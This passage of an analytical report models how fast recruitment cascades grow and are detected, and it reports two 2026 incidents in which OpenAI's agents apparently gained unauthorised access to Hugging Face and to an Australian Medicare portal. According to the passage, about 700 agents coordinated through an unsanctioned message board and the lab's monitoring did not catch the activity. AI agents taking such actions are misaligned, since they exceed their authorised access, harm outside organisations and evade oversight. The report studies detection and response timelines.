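How well existing automated systems perform depends heavily on the task. Meta says its systems typically block Doppelganger's crude adverts before anyone sees them, whereas Google's blocklist flagged fewer than a fifth of the phishing addresses on a list that Google could not see. The language model that picked out corrective comments on X was 91% accurate, but recruitment messages may be harder to classify because a church or a trade union could send a very similar invitation. Schroeder and Badji also suggest that gaps in training data for African languages may affect defences as well as attacks.

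### How long the 2026 agent incidents took to surface

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers, and the company found out only later. Both incidents involved software agents rather than human recruits, but they show how long each step of a response can take.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised activity | Main attack from 8 July, with a peak on 11–13 July | 19 June |
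| OpenAI identifies its own agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| First disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible | OpenAI emails the Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI's public admission or the agency's response | OpenAI accepts responsibility on 21 July | The agency takes the portal offline on 15 September |

The Hugging Face dates come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face, an AI company, did not know who was responsible for the attack. The same article reports that Hugging Face needed two days from detection to stop the intrusion, and that it used an AI model with open weights to do so. OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running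 the test. The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on 19 July, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have triggered a faster response.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, as Forlini reports. The agents joined over time, and hundreds were using one agent's discovery within hours. Growth from one agent to 200 takes more than seven doublings. This speed is a poor guide to how fast people could join a cascade, because the agents ran on just two models, worked on similar tasks and did not need days to think about an invitation.

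The Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, up to 54 days after it happened. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at least 29 days after finding the incident. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later and took the portal offline four days after that.

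The response delay was therefore at least 34 days. A cascade that doubled weekly would have grown about 29-fold in that time. Better detection software could have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, but not the 29 days OpenAI then took to tell the agency. Services Australia rated the incident as low-impact, so it might have acted faster against something that was visibly spreading.

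### The standard example with AI on both sides

The table starts from the standard example, in which R is 2, recruits take seven days to recruit, δ is 0.001 a day and the response delay is 21 days. Each later row changes one quantity. These changes are assumptions, because the evidence above does not show how far AI would shift any of these quantities in a real cascade.

| Change | Mean size at detection | Mean size at action |
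|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 800 |
| AI signs up the first 100 members | 200 | 1,600 |
| AI helps recruits to recruit, so R rises to 2.5 | 130 | 2,100 |
| Faster replies cut the generation time to five days | 140 | 2,600 |
| Careful targeting halves δ | 200 | 1,600 |
| Logs and shared patterns raise δ fivefold | 21 | 170 |
| Automated review cuts the response delay to seven days | 100 | 200 |

Signing up the first 100 members directly only doubles the group's size when responders act, partly because a larger group attracts attention sooner. The median time to detection falls from 43 days to about five. Raising R to 2.5 makes the cascade larger and harder to stop, since responders would then have to prevent 60% of recruiting instead of half.

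If AI raises R, speeds up replies and improves targeting, the cascade reaches about 17,000 members before anyone acts. Fivefold better detection reduces this to about 3,500, cutting the delay to a week reduces it to about 1,300, and doing both reduces it to about 270.

In the original example, by contrast, better detection helps slightly more than faster action. With AI recruiters, faster action helps more because the cascade doubles in less than four days, so acting two weeks sooner prevents nearly four doublings instead of two. Defenders who use AI to find cascades earlier but still take three weeks to act would lose much of the benefit.
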